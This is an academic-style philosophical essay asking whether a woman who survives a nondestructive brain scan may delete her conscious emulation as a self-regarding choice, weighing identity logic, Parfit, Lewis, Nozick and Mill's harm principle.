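# Whether Controlling Your Own Brain Emulation Is a Choice About Yourself

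## What the claim says and what must be true for it to succeed

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technique for copying the working structure of a particular brain into a computer and running the copy. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, call a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs by any means, and an emulation only if it produces them through the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, the model would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would either find the memory or report that it was missing.

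Making an emulation requires scanning a brain. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes nondestructive uploading, in which a very fine form of brain imaging records a living person's neurons and synapses. The person goes on living while a computer runs the copy. Chalmers saw no near prospect of such technology. Current methods of mapping a brain down to its synapses work only after death, on tissue that has been preserved and cut into very thin slices.

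Complete maps of that kind exist only for small animals, as Zanichelli and colleagues report, and the largest piece of human brain mapped at the same resolution is about one cubic millimetre. Nobody has yet emulated even a fly. The MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology announced a full wiring map in *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026), and days later the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that "we have not uploaded flies".

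The dispute is therefore hypothetical for now. It is about a person who survives such a scan unharmed and then claims the right to pause, restrict or delete the emulation because, she argues, it is no one but her. The claim matters most if the emulation is conscious. Chalmers thinks a good enough emulation would be, but biological theorists of consciousness disagree. From here on, we assume that the emulation has experiences as real as anyone's.

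### The case of Mara

Mara is 40. On 1 March a clinic scans her brain without harming her, and a few minutes later her emulation wakes in a virtual room. It remembers Mara's life up to the moment she lay down in the scanner. Two conscious beings now answer to her name, the original, who is the living biological Mara, and the emulation. The pre-scan person is the woman who lay down in the scanner. Part of the dispute is whether she became the original, the emulation or somehow both.

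The original wants to delete the emulation, but the emulation objects. The original has the password, is sober and well informed, and has kept no backup, so deletion would be final.

Suppose the original tries to control her emulation at one of three times. One minute after the emulation starts, the two minds are nearly identical, although the emulation has already learned which of the two it is. After a month, each has weeks of experience that the other lacks. After a year, the emulation may have friends and work that the original knows nothing about. Each time, the original gives the same defense, "It is me, and what I do with myself is my own business."

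### The identity argument

Spelled out, her defence is an argument with three premises.

1. **Identity.** The emulation is the same person as Mara.
2. **Self-regard.** What Mara does to the same person as herself, she does to herself.
3. **Authority.** A competent adult has the last word on what affects only that adult.
4. **Conclusion.** So Mara has the last word on whether to delete the emulation.

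Strictly, her argument also requires that deletion affect no third party, because the authority premise covers only what affects the chooser alone. Mill's answer to that difficulty comes later. If that requirement is granted and "same person" means the same thing throughout, the conclusion follows. But any one of the premises could be false while the other two were true.

The identity premise requires more than the emulation being exactly like Mara. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If someone kills the twin, Chalmers survives, so the twin is not him. If the emulation is related to Mara as the twin is to Chalmers, the other two premises can still be true, but they don't support her claim, because the emulation's life is not the life over which she has full authority.

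Many people will be inclined at first to reject the identity premise. Chalmers describes a case much like Mara's, in which a man called Dave is uploaded nondestructively, leaving a biological "BioDave" and a digital "DigiDave". Chalmers writes that it is natural for BioDave to regard himself as Dave and DigiDave as a branch-line copy, and natural to think that Dave's friends and possessions stay with BioDave. But the premise has defenders. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, disputes that only the person with the original body carries on the earlier identity, and the entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt has argued that a person and a faithful digital copy of their mind share one identity.

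The self-regard premise looks obvious, but it could be false, depending on what "same person" means. Mark Walker's paper *Personal Identity and Uploading* distinguishes types from tokens. If the word "the" appears twenty times on a page, the page contains twenty tokens of one type. *Hamlet* is also a type, so it survives the loss of Shakespeare's manuscript if a faithful copy exists. Walker argues that uploading preserves a person as a type though not as a token, and that this may be worth having. Suppose he is right and Mara means "same person" in the type sense. Then her identity premise is true. But burning one copy of *Hamlet* doesn't damage the others, and the original who deletes the emulation loses no memory and feels no pain. She has acted on another token of her type, which is not what people ordinarily mean by doing something to oneself.

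Mara could answer that she means identity in the strict sense, in which she and the emulation are one thing. The self-regard premise is then close to a truism, because whatever happens to the emulation happens to Mara. But the identity premise becomes far harder to establish. In the loose sense, the identity premise is easy to establish but the self-regard premise is doubtful. This is the argument's weakest point, so anyone judging her claim should have her choose one sense and use it in both premises.

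John Stuart Mill described a similar slide in politics in *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that under "self-government" the people who exercise the power are not always the people who live under it, so the arrangement can be less harmless than it sounds.

The remaining requirement is that Mara has the final authority to decide. Even if she and the emulation are strictly one person, so that deletion is something she does to herself, it does not follow that she has this authority, because there may be things that even a competent adult is not entitled to do to herself. Mill, for example, thought people should not be allowed to sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to end it.

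C. L. Ten's *Weak Paternalism*, a chapter on the Victorian Web, distinguishes the weak paternalism Mill accepted from the strong paternalism he rejected. Weak paternalism permits interference only when something has impaired the decision, as when a man starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe. It does not permit interfering with Mara's decision, which is informed and calm. Strong paternalism permits interference even with a fully voluntary choice, so wherever it is correct, the authority premise is false.

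Mill generally opposed strong paternalism, so the slavery case is awkward for his readers. One possible explanation, from Ten, is that when a slaveholder enforces an old contract against a slave who refuses to obey, the case falls somewhere between harming oneself and harming another, because the slave once consented but now refuses. Mara's case is similar. Someone is refusing at the moment of deletion, so it does not look much like a private risk such as mountain climbing, even if both parties to the dispute are the same person.

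### What "same person" has to mean

Philosophers distinguish numerical identity from qualitative identity. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* explains, X and Y are numerically identical if they are one thing rather than two, and qualitatively identical if they are exactly alike. Either can hold without the other. Two new coins from the same die are practically indistinguishable, but they are still two coins. Mara at 40 is very unlike Mara at 10, yet on any ordinary view she is one person who has changed. The emulation's resemblance to Mara one minute after the scan is therefore evidence of how well the machine worked, but it doesn't settle whether Mara and the emulation are one person or two.

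Numerical identity obeys strict logical rules, and most of the trouble in Mara's case comes from them. Everything is identical with itself. And if X is Y, then whatever is true of X is true of Y, since there is only one thing for it to be true of. Two further rules follow from these:

- *Symmetry.* Suppose X is Y. X is identical with X, so by the rule about shared truths Y is identical with X as well.
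- *Transitivity.* Suppose X is Y and Y is Z. Being identical with Z is true of Y, and X just is Y, so X is identical with Z.

The identity argument applies equally to the emulation. If the emulation is Mara, it too is a competent adult, and what it does to the original it does to itself. By the original's own reasoning, the emulation has final authority over whether the biological Mara goes on living. An argument that would allow each of them to destroy the other cannot explain why the original's decision should prevail. If the original has priority, it must come from something she has and the emulation lacks, such as the older body or legal title to the computer, which would be a different argument needing its own defence.

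Identity is transitive, so if the pre-scan person is the original and is also the emulation, then the original is the emulation. This rules out a position many people would like to hold, that the pre-scan person became both the original and the emulation but the two are now different people. Someone who finds it absurd that the original is the emulation must deny that the pre-scan person is the original, deny that she is the emulation, or deny that what connects people over time is strict identity.

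The claim that the original and the emulation are one person can easily look absurd. At three in the morning on 1 April, the original is asleep and the emulation is reading, so that one person would be both asleep and awake. A defender can reply that Mara has two bodies and is asleep in one and awake in the other, just as someone can have one warm hand and one cold. The reply is coherent, but it relies heavily on the comparison with hands, which do not form opposed intentions about whether one of them should exist.

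Psychological theories of personal identity use two more terms to describe what ties a person to her past. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct mental links between someone at one time and someone at another, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and it comes in degrees. *Psychological continuity* is an overlapping chain of strong connectedness.

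The chain is needed to answer an eighteenth-century objection from Thomas Reid, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) retells. Reid imagined a boy who steals apples, grows up to be an officer who remembers the theft, and ends as an old general who remembers being the officer but has forgotten the theft. If memory made identity, the general would be the officer and the officer would be the boy, yet the general would not be the boy. Direct memory, unlike identity, is not transitive, so the two cannot be the same relation. A chain of overlapping memories avoids this problem because it connects the general to the boy through the officer. But the chain in Reid's example follows a single life, while Mara's branches when she is scanned.

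### Mill and the line around the self

Mill is the classic source of the authority premise. Under his harm principle, others may use power over an adult against that adult's will only to prevent harm to someone else. They may argue, plead and warn, but they may not compel people for their own good. Mill writes, "Over himself, over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign." He applied this only to people in the maturity of their faculties and excluded children.

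Mill's readers call the sphere of sovereignty self-regarding conduct. It includes conduct that affects only the agent, "directly, and in the first instance", and conduct that affects others only with their free and undeceived consent. All other conduct is other-regarding, and society may at least consider whether to intervene in it.

Whether a choice is about oneself or someone else can determine whether others may override it. Wilkinson (2023) illustrates this with paired medical cases in *The harm principle, personal identity and identity-relative paternalism*. James, a competent man in his late fifties with health problems, refuses a COVID-19 vaccine because he believes that it contains a tracking microchip. On the usual liberal view, his refusal stands. In the paired case, James has an intellectual disability, and his mother refuses on his behalf for the same sort of reason. Wilkinson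 thinks others clearly should overrule her. The risk to James is as great in both cases and the reason just as poor, but in the second case someone else is choosing for him. (Wilkinson doubts that the distinction is so sharp, partly because of Derek Parfit's claim that people ought not to do to their future selves what it would be wrong to do to others.) Mara is in effect claiming that her case is like James's refusal, not his mother's.

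Mill himself states the standard objection to the idea of a self-regarding sphere in the fourth chapter of *On Liberty*. No one is entirely isolated, and a person who ruins his health or fortune hurts those who depend on him and sets a bad example. Later critics took the objection further. Ten's *The Traditional Interpretation*, also on the Victorian Web, cites Robert Paul Wolff's remark that a devout Calvinist may suffer as much from having a Catholic in the community as from a blow to the face. If every effect counts, nothing important is self-regarding, and the harm principle protects only trivial conduct.

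Mill concedes that what people do to themselves can affect others, but he denies that all such effects count. An act is no longer protected when it breaks "a distinct and assignable obligation" to another person, or when it causes definite damage, or a definite risk of damage, to an individual or the public. He thinks nobody should be punished just for being drunk, but a soldier should be punished for being drunk on duty. He argues that society can bear the inconvenience of merely "constructive" harm for the sake of freedom. Such harm breaks no specific duty and perceptibly hurts no particular person except the agent.

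Scholars disagree about how to draw the line. J. C. Rees proposed that self-regarding acts may affect other people but do not affect their *interests*. Ten replies that Rees lets prevailing standards settle what counts as an interest, so the majority decides how much liberty the minority has, which is the tyranny Mill feared. Ten reads Mill as drawing the line between direct and indirect effects. An effect is indirect when it reaches other people only because they dislike the act or think it wrong. This seems the better reading of Mill, and it helps Mara most.

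It lets Mara answer nearly every bystander's objection and keep the basic decision for herself. A neighbour who is horrified by the deletion is affected only indirectly, and that doesn't count. A sister who has grown fond of the emulation has a real grievance, but Mill treats grief caused to one's family as a ground for reproach, not punishment. If the emulation has promised a client a translation by June, that promise creates an assignable obligation, and Mara may have to answer for the breach.

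Deletion affects the emulation directly and completely, whatever onlookers feel about it, so Mill's reply about the onlookers does not settle whether the act harms someone else. If the emulation is a different person from Mara, deleting it is a very clear case of other-regarding harm. If it is Mara, the act may be self-regarding. The harm principle cannot decide between these, because it assumes we already know whether Mara and the emulation are one person or two.

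Mill's reasons for the principle are more useful here than its wording. In the same chapter of *On Liberty*, he argues that each person has the greatest stake in their own well-being and knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else could. He concludes that in personal concerns "the decision ought to rest with those who are to abide the consequences." These reasons give the original a weak claim to control the emulation, even if the two are one person. The deletion ends the emulation's experience, while she carries on with her day. One minute after the emulation starts, she can guess very well what it values, though she cannot feel what it feels. After a year, she would have to ask it what it values. A defender could answer that Mill was writing about people who each have one body, and that his word "himself" settles who is sovereign whatever his reasons were. That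 reading is possible, but it abandons the reasons Mill gave for the rule.

The identity premise should be tested first, because the other two depend on it. On some theories, personal identity depends on psychological continuity; on Robert Nozick's, it depends on which candidate most closely continues the earlier person; on others, it depends on the living body or brain. Mara's judge therefore needs a way to decide when these theories disagree, and a way to tell whether the passage of a minute, a month or a year makes any difference. These problems should be addressed before granting Mara the identity premise for the sake of argument and turning to self-regard and authority. The questions then are which of two opposed voices speaks for a single person, whether a choice made before the scan can bind the one who wakes up in the computer, and how much power over a conscious being a shared identity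 could confer.

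## Checking identity by psychological continuity when a mind branches

Thirty years before Chalmers wrote about BioDave and DigiDave, Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) described a traveller who goes to Mars by radio. A scanner on Earth destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars then uses the record to build a replica out of new matter. The replica wakes up with the traveller's memories and plans, and with the cut he got shaving that morning. Some people regard this as a quick way to travel, while others think the traveller has died and somebody exactly like him has taken over his life.

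Later in the story, the operators switch to a scanner that leaves the traveller's body in place. He presses the button, nothing seems to happen, and he steps out to learn that he can talk to himself on Mars by video link. He also learns that the new scanner has damaged his heart and that he has a few days to live. Parfit calls this the branch-line case, and the man on Earth is on the short branch. His replica feels nothing when he pinches himself, and has forty years ahead with the same wife, children and unfinished book.

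Mara's position is much like the traveller's, except that she is healthy and is the one who wants the other gone. Asking her and the emulation who they are won't help, since both will sincerely answer "Mara". *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving humans for possible revival, includes one respondent's remark that a faithful emulation of someone who was enthusiastic about surviving as an emulation would still be enthusiastic, because that enthusiasm is part of what makes it faithful.

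On what Parfit calls the psychological criterion, someone today is the same person as someone in the past if a chain of strong psychological connectedness joins them, the chain has the right kind of cause, and no one else is psychologically continuous with that past person. Connectedness over a day is strong if the number of direct psychological links is at least half the number that hold over any day in nearly every actual person's life.

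Whether the emulation is psychologically continuous with the original woman depends on what counts as "the right kind of cause". Memories normally persist through the continued existence of a brain, so if the cause must be the normal one, the emulation doesn't qualify and Mara's identity premise fails. Parfit prefers versions that allow any reliable cause, or any cause at all. He compares artificial eyes that give a blind person accurate visual experiences by an unusual route. We might dispute whether this is really seeing, but it would be just as good. Mara needs one of Parfit's versions to make a psychological case, but then both she and the emulation are continuous with the woman who lay down in the scanner.

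### The transitivity proof

Write P for the pre-scan person, O for the original and E for the emulation.

1. P is O. (Mara got up from the scanner and went home.)
2. P is E. (Mara woke in the virtual room.)
3. O is P. This follows from line 1, because identity is symmetric.
4. O is E. This follows from lines 3 and 2, because identity is transitive.
5. If O is E, whatever is true of O is true of E.
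6. On the morning of 1 April, O is in her kitchen with a headache and wants the emulation gone. E is in the virtual room, has no headache and wants to go on living.
7. So something is true of O that is not true of E, and O is not E.

Lines 4 and 7 contradict each other. Few philosophers want to give up the logic of identity, so they usually reject or reinterpret line 1 or line 2, for instance by denying that "P" names only one person.

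The identity argument needs line 4 because the woman who wants to press delete is the original, and the emulation must be the same person as she is on the day she presses it. It isn't enough that each of them continues the woman who lay down on 1 March, since they could both continue her without being the same person as each other, just as two sisters can have the same mother.

*Self-consciousness and personal identity in quantum panprotopsychism* (2025) offers a way out by denying that anyone could build a true duplicate, since a theorem of quantum mechanics forbids exact copying of quantum states. Neither teleportation nor brain division could then produce two exact copies of one person, and transitivity is preserved. This doesn't help Mara. If being her requires her exact quantum state, an emulation that copies her brain only to some chosen level of biological detail was never her. If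 being her doesn't require that exact state, an inexact copy can still be psychologically continuous with her, as she is with herself after a night's sleep, and the proof still holds.

### When neither successor is the pre-scan person

The standard repair keeps the psychological theory and adds a condition against branching. Noonan (2023), in *Fission, Self-Interest and Commonsense Ethics*, traces how Sydney Shoemaker and other followers of Locke arrived at it. Suppose surgeons move Brown's brain into Robinson's skull, and the man who wakes up has Brown's memories and character. Most modern philosophers agree that he is Brown. He would still be Brown if the surgeons had moved one hemisphere and destroyed the other. But if they move the two hemispheres into different heads, the two people who wake up can't both be Brown. Neither has a better claim than the other, so neither is Brown. Psychological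 continuity therefore amounts to identity only when it doesn't branch.

If we look only at psychology, Mara's two successors are equally good candidates for being her. So the pre-scan Mara stopped existing on 1 March, and neither the emulation nor the woman who drove home is her. The identity premise is therefore false. Whether the original's body breaks the tie is a question for Nozick's theory.

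That is hard to believe. Suppose the clinic stores the scan for a week before running it. For that week, the woman at home is Mara. When a technician starts the program, Mara ceases to exist, though nobody at home notices any change. Parfit tells a similar story in which a traveller arrives safely on Mars and then ceases to exist because scientists near Jupiter have made a second replica. Many philosophers find it incredible that a person's survival could depend on what happens to somebody else far away, which is also a problem for Nozick's theory. The clause also has to cover rivals who no longer exist. If it covered only living ones, deleting the emulation would bring the pre-scan Mara back, which would give the original a strange reason to delete it.

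Noonan also points to a moral problem. We ordinarily think only the person who did something deserves punishment or reward for it. If Mara embezzled money in February and was later scanned, then on this view nobody alive after the scan is the person who did it, so nobody deserves the punishment. In a society where people could branch at will, criminals could escape punishment by getting scanned.

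### What Parfit puts in place of identity

Parfit accepts that neither successor is the earlier person, but he denies that this is bad. In a case he calls My Division, surgeons transplant half of his brain into the body of each of his two identical brothers. Parfit would survive if only one transplant worked. When both work, his relation to each resulting person has everything it would have had if the other transplant had failed. He asks how "a double success" could be a failure. He compares someone who treats division as death to someone who refuses a drug that would double his remaining years because he confuses two with zero.

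He concludes that identity is not what matters in survival. What matters is Relation R, which is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with any cause. He writes personal identity as a sum:

PI = R + U

Here U is the fact that R holds uniquely, between one earlier person and one later person. Whether U holds depends on whether there is another successor, but the relation between the earlier person and each successor is the same either way. So nearly all the value of identity must come from R. Parfit allows that U may matter a little. Two successors who want to write the same book would get in each other's way, and a partner could not give both of them undivided attention. But having two successors could also be an advantage, since one could become a novelist and the other a philosopher.

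In Noonan's version of the argument, someone will torture every survivor of the operation equally. With one transplant, you will exist and suffer, but with two, the non-branching clause implies that you will not exist. It would be mad to choose the double transplant to escape the torture, so strict identity can't be what we care about.

Parfit's position damages the identity premise even though it allows Mara to call the emulation herself. He thinks the best description of a division is that neither successor is the earlier person, but he also thinks the question is empty. When the French Socialist Party split in 1881, one could know everything that happened without deciding which of the new parties, if either, was the old one. In the branch-line case, he writes, he could regard his replica as himself, in a second stream of consciousness, without making a factual error. But he also says of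 My Division, "How we choose to describe this case has no rational or moral significance." If Parfit is right, calling the emulation herself brings Mara no closer to a right to delete it, because the wording adds no fact.

Relation R itself doesn't help her much either. It gave the woman in the scanner about as much reason to care what happens to the emulation as to care about her own future, which is a reason to want the emulation to do well.

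### Two people in one scanner

To keep both transitivity and the common-sense view that people survive branching, David Lewis denied that there was only one person before the scan. His theory uses person-stages, brief slices of a person's life that think and walk about as persons do. He defines a person as a maximal collection of stages that all bear Relation R to one another, where "maximal" means that no larger collection of this kind contains it. In *Homunculi are people too!*, Gilmore calls this definition the heart of Lewis's theory. Philosophers now call the resulting view multiple occupancy, and Gilmore compares it to two roads that share a stretch and then fork.

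Mara's forty years of stages form one such collection with the original's stages after the scan, and another with the emulation's stages. So two people lay in the scanner, and they shared every stage until 1 March. This makes "P" ambiguous in the proof. Line 1 is true of one person and line 2 of the other, so line 4 does not follow.

On this view the original and the emulation were two people before the scan as well as after it, so the identity premise is false at every date. The emulation also gains standing that it lacks under the non-branching clause, because it went to Mara's school and had Mara's childhood. The original therefore can't dismiss it as a newcomer that began in March.

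Many philosophers find it hard to take seriously Lewis's view that two people are present before the division. Sider (1996), in *All the World's a Stage*, imagines being alone in a room before dividing and asks whether the other person is hiding under the bed, and why the two don't weigh 300 pounds between them. Lewis can reply that they share their present stage, so there is one body to weigh, and that for everyday purposes we count people who share a stage as one. Similarly, if two roads run together where someone has to cross, we would naturally tell her that she has one road to cross. Sider thinks this isn't really counting, because Lewis still has to answer "two" if we ask how many numerically distinct people are in the room.

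Briggs and Nolan, in *Utility Monsters for the Fission Age*, also find a moral oddity. Six people are about to share a pie. A sixth of it is worth 32 units of enjoyment to each, and every further slice is worth half as much as the one before. One of them announces that doctors will divide her into a hundred people next week. Under multiple occupancy, she is already a hundred people. If the other five give her their slices, they lose 160 units between them, but the hundred gain 31 each, or 3,100 in total. Anyone who thinks we should maximise the total wellbeing of persons must therefore give her the whole pie. If Mara's clinic planned to run a hundred emulations, she could make the same demand the day before the scan. One could avoid this by counting the wellbeing of stages instead, but that means giving up the idea that persons are the units that count.

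The objection most relevant to Mara comes from Parfit. Lewis had argued that identity and Relation R can both be what matters, because whenever stages bear R to one another, at least one person has them all. Suppose one of the two people dies soon after the division and the other lives for many years. The shared stage before the division bears R to the survivor's later stages. Parfit objects in *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters*, "But isn't this the wrong person?" The one who dies early gets nothing out of the other's long life.

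Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, answers that before the division neither person can want survival for himself alone. They share a stage, so they share every thought, and one thought can't be a selfish wish on behalf of each separately. At most they can think "let us survive". This could mean "let all of us survive", but Lewis believes people mostly have the weaker wish, "let at least one of us survive". He illustrates it with an insurance company that records your mind from time to time and, if you die in an accident, plays the latest recording into a fresh brain. If you would be content with that, apart from worries about the new body, your wish to survive is the weaker one.

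Lewis's point holds only for stages that the two people share. It therefore doesn't support the original if she argues that before the scan they only wanted one of them to go on, and that after the deletion one of them will. The emulation stopped sharing stages with her on 1 March, and since then it has been able to want, and has wanted, its own survival.

### Stages that will be two different people

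Sider accepts Lewis's stages but thinks that a person is a stage. "Mara was once a child" is then true because an earlier stage was a child and stands in the right relation, which may be psychological continuity, to the present one. One objection is that this makes Mara's childhood somebody else's. Sider replies that Mara herself has the property of having once been a child, even though another stage is part of the explanation.

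According to stage theory, Mara could truly say before the scan, "I will be the original, and I will be the emulation," but not "I will be both the original and the emulation," because that would require a single future stage that is both. Lines 1 and 2 of the proof then express a relation between stages, not identity, so line 4 doesn't follow. Of all the theories that treat Mara's two successors as different people, this one comes closest to what people want to say about her, which is that she becomes each of them even though they are different people.

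Stage theory may let the original argue that controlling her emulation is a choice about herself. On this theory, she isn't strictly identical even with herself tomorrow. Yet what she does to herself tomorrow is surely self-regarding, so a self-regarding choice can't require strict identity. It must be enough that she *will be* the later stage. Whether the woman in the kitchen on 2 March will be the emulation on 3 March depends on whether psychological continuity can run from one branch to the other.

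### Branching identity and the half-or-more rule

Some defenders of uploading accept that identity can branch. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, argue that duplication gives no reason to think identity favours the original brain. They refer readers to Michael Cerullo, among others, for the details of nondestructive copying. Cerullo thinks philosophers have biased the question by asking about numerical identity, which by definition can't branch. He asks instead whether consciousness continues, and proposes a theory called psychological branching identity. In its general form, consciousness continues from one conscious being to another if the later one contains at least half of the psychological structure the earlier one had at a given moment, and starts running at any time after that moment.

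He takes the figure of one half from people who remain conscious with one hemisphere and from split-brain patients. It is a cautious guess, and he thinks the true threshold is an empirical matter. He admits that the general form leaves awkward questions about time, such as whether two uploads made a minute apart share an identity. So he falls back on an instantaneous version, in which the copy starts running at the moment whose structure it preserves.

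It isn't clear that this escapes the proof. Cerullo defines continuity of consciousness as the continuation of experience within the same entity, and "same entity" reintroduces numerical identity. If he drops the phrase, consciousness can branch, but continuing in both successors doesn't make them one entity.

On Cerullo's account, the brain and the upload are both continuous with the earlier person when the upload is made, but they then have separate experiences and become different selves. The identity premise might therefore hold for Mara for an instant at most. One minute after it starts, the emulation has already found out which of the two it is.

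The general definition seems more favorable to her. On 1 April the emulation surely contains well over half of the psychological structure that the original had on 2 March, since they share forty years. Read literally, the definition would imply that consciousness continues from the original to the emulation, although nothing has passed between them since the scan. Cerullo rules this out by further assuming that the later being is made only from components of the earlier one. The clinic made the emulation from the pre-scan Mara and took nothing from the woman who went home.

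*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a related view that applies more directly to deletion. Kenneth Hayworth holds that identity consists mainly of memories, so creating and deleting branches may be permissible in some contexts as long as the memories persist. Mara has kept no backup. Deleting the emulation a minute after the scan would destroy a minute of memories, and deleting it after a year would destroy a year of them, so even on Hayworth's view her case gets worse as time passes.

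### Does Relation R cross from one branch to the other?

Describing the case as one person with two bodies and a divided mind would give Mara exactly what she needs. Parfit grants that this description is coherent. He thinks a mind could divide for ten minutes inside one body and then reunite, and that we would still call this one person. But when the two streams of consciousness have separate bodies and never rejoin, he thinks the description greatly distorts our concept of a person. Years later the two might play tennis without recognising each other, and we would have to say that one person was playing against himself and thought his opponent was a stranger.

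He also objects to the idea that the two successors together make up the earlier person, as the Pope's three crowns make up one crown. He asks whether three people would be fighting if the successors fought a duel. Even if the idea were right, it wouldn't help the original, because she would be one part of Mara trying to get rid of another, with no better claim than the emulation to speak for the whole.

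Psychological continuity would support the one-person description if Relation R held directly between the original and the emulation. Seibt's *Fission, sameness, and survival* argues that, on Parfit's own specifications, it does hold across the branches as well as along them, a result Seibt calls "interbranch survival". This might happen because a strong chain of memories and intentions runs from the original on 2 March back to the woman in the scanner, and another runs forward from her to the emulation on 2 March. Together they form an overlapping chain from the original to the emulation, unless chains have to keep to one direction in time.

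Seibt argues that either Parfit's notion of personal identity is circular, or Relation R fails to capture what we ordinarily mean by survival, or talk of people branching is empty. The notion may be circular because Parfit's criterion requires that no *different person* be continuous with the earlier one. If the two successors also bear R to each other, we can't tell whether they are different people without already knowing what makes someone the same person. Seibt doesn't think this ruins Parfit's larger project, and suggests that Parfit's argument can still separate sameness from numerical identity.

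If R holds across branches, then under Lewis's definition Mara's forty shared years and everything after them on both branches would make up one person, and the identity premise would be true.

But the link across the branches is the wrong kind, because it consists only of a common cause. Both Maras remember breakfast on 1 March. The breakfast caused both memories through a single brain, and neither memory caused the other. If the original forgets the breakfast next week, the emulation will still remember it. If the original resolves on 2 March to apologise to her sister, that resolution will never lead the emulation to apologise. Relation R is meant to capture how a person's earlier states shape her later ones, so it is reasonable to require that chains run forward in time, with each link causing the next. Parfit seems to have assumed this, since his reply to Lewis treats the later stages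 on the two branches as not bearing R to each other.

This answer fits less well with Parfit's 1984 view that the dying man's relation to his replica contains almost everything that matters, although no chain runs forward from one to the other after the scan. He defends this view with the example of a sleeping pill he had taken. You stay awake for an hour after taking the pill but later remember only the first half. During the second half-hour, he says, you are not psychologically continuous with whoever wakes up in the morning, and if you solve a problem you have to leave yourself a note. Yet nobody would regard falling asleep then as death. Mara could use the example to argue that she and the emulation can be one person with no forward chain between them.

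Parfit's analogy with the sleeper seems weaker than he makes it. She loses half an hour of new memories and intentions, but her character, beliefs and older memories persist overnight in the same brain, so they cause her mental states in the morning. After the scan, nothing in the original causes anything in the emulation in that way. If Parfit is right about what matters, the dying man may still take comfort in his replica, because both continue the man who pressed the button. That gives the branches a reason to care about each other, but it is far from enough to make them one person.

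### Self-interest before and after the scan

Mara's argument also relies on an ordinary notion of self-interest, and Jacob Ross has argued that branching undermines this notion whatever theory of identity we adopt. In Ross's cases, as Noonan sets them out, Clive has known nothing but torture. He can have the right half of his brain replaced with a duplicate, leaving one survivor who faces ten more years of torture. Or he can divide, leaving one person with the left half who faces ten more years and another with the right half who faces nine. Intuitively, he has no important reason to prefer dividing, which only adds another tortured life. But if branching ends his existence, as the non-branching clause implies, then dividing is in his self-interest.

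Multiple occupancy avoids this result, because everyone who exists before the operation survives it and suffers. Ross therefore adds a coin toss. In the single operation, the toss decides which half the surgeons keep, and the survivor gets ten years either way. If Clive divides, it decides which successor gets ten years and which gets nine, so each has an even chance of either and an average of 9.5 years. Ross argues that self-interest therefore favours dividing even under multiple occupancy.

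Noonan replies that nobody can make that calculation, because if the division is going to happen, there are already two people, and neither can single himself out. Neither can wonder, "Will I be the one who gets nine years?" They can only think, "One of us will get ten years and the other nine," which they know for certain. The average of 9.5 years is not a prospect for either of them, so it gives them no reason to act.

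This is ingenious, but Sider's criticism of Lewis gives a reason to doubt it. Someone in a coma can't form wishes, yet if she will be tortured when she wakes, that is bad for her now. What is good or bad for a person doesn't seem to depend on what she can think. If so, each of the two people in Clive's body faces an even chance of nine or ten years, whether or not he can form that thought. Noonan can reply that a reason for choosing must be one the chooser can grasp, and the coma case doesn't refute that. But he has to accept that Mara, in the waiting room, can't have an ordinary thought about herself if the scan will go ahead.

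Ross's other argument looks back from after the operation. This time the left-hand successor gets nine years and the right-hand one ten. Had the surgeons kept only the right half, there would have been one survivor with ten years. Ross says the left-hand successor has no important self-interested reason to be glad of the division, because it produced the same world with nine more years of torture in it. Noonan disagrees. Once the division is over, this person can think "I". He can think that otherwise he would have been the single survivor and would have had ten years, and he can reasonably prefer nine. (This relies on the claim that the single survivor represents him in the world where no division took place, which not everyone will grant.)

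Noonan's defence of self-interest therefore implies that each successor has their own self-interest as soon as they can think about themselves separately. Mara's emulation can do this within a minute of waking. When it thinks "I want to live", it means only itself, and when the original Mara says "what I do with myself is my own business", she is talking about somebody else.

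## Checking identity by Nozick's closest-continuer rule

The original and the emulation have equal psychological claims to be the woman who was scanned, so under the non-branching clause neither of them is her. But only the original still has her body. Under the closest-continuer theory in Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), a difference of this kind can decide which of them is her.

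To be the earlier person, a later candidate must first be her continuer. Noonan's *Personal Identity* (2003) explains that the candidate's qualities must develop causally out of hers, so that if hers had been different, its own would have been different too. The emulation passes this test, but a stranger who resembled Mara by coincidence would fail. The candidate must also continue her more closely than any rival does, and closely enough to be her if it had no rivals. She no longer exists if no candidate is close enough, or if several are and none is significantly closer than the rest.

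Nozick meant the rule to cover anything that lasts through time, and it is most plausible with ships. In a puzzle that Hobbes describes, Theseus replaces his ship plank by plank, while a rival collects the old planks and builds a second ship from them. Most people, if pressed, would say that the repaired ship is Theseus's. But if Theseus had instead just taken his ship apart and later rebuilt it from the same planks, the rebuilt ship would clearly be his. So being built from the old planks seems to be enough to make a ship Theseus's only when there is no competing ship.

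### Who decides what counts as close

The rule needs a measure of closeness. Nozick allows that how much each sort of continuity counts may depend on the kind of thing in question, and for persons he gives great weight to psychology. But he also thinks that people have some say in the weights. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, contrasts persons with ships. We assign a ship its weights because we made the concept of a ship, whereas a person assigns her own, can change them during her life, and needn't use the same ones as anybody else. She must still choose within the shared concept of a person, so she can't define herself as a number, for example.

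*The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (Barrette, 2008) interprets Nozick's rule as measuring closeness along the dimensions a person cares about, so how closely someone continues her often matches how much she cares about that continuer. Two people could therefore undergo the same scan and differ in how closely their emulations continue them, for example if one thinks of her body as a vehicle for her mind and the other is a dancer who can't imagine being herself without her body.

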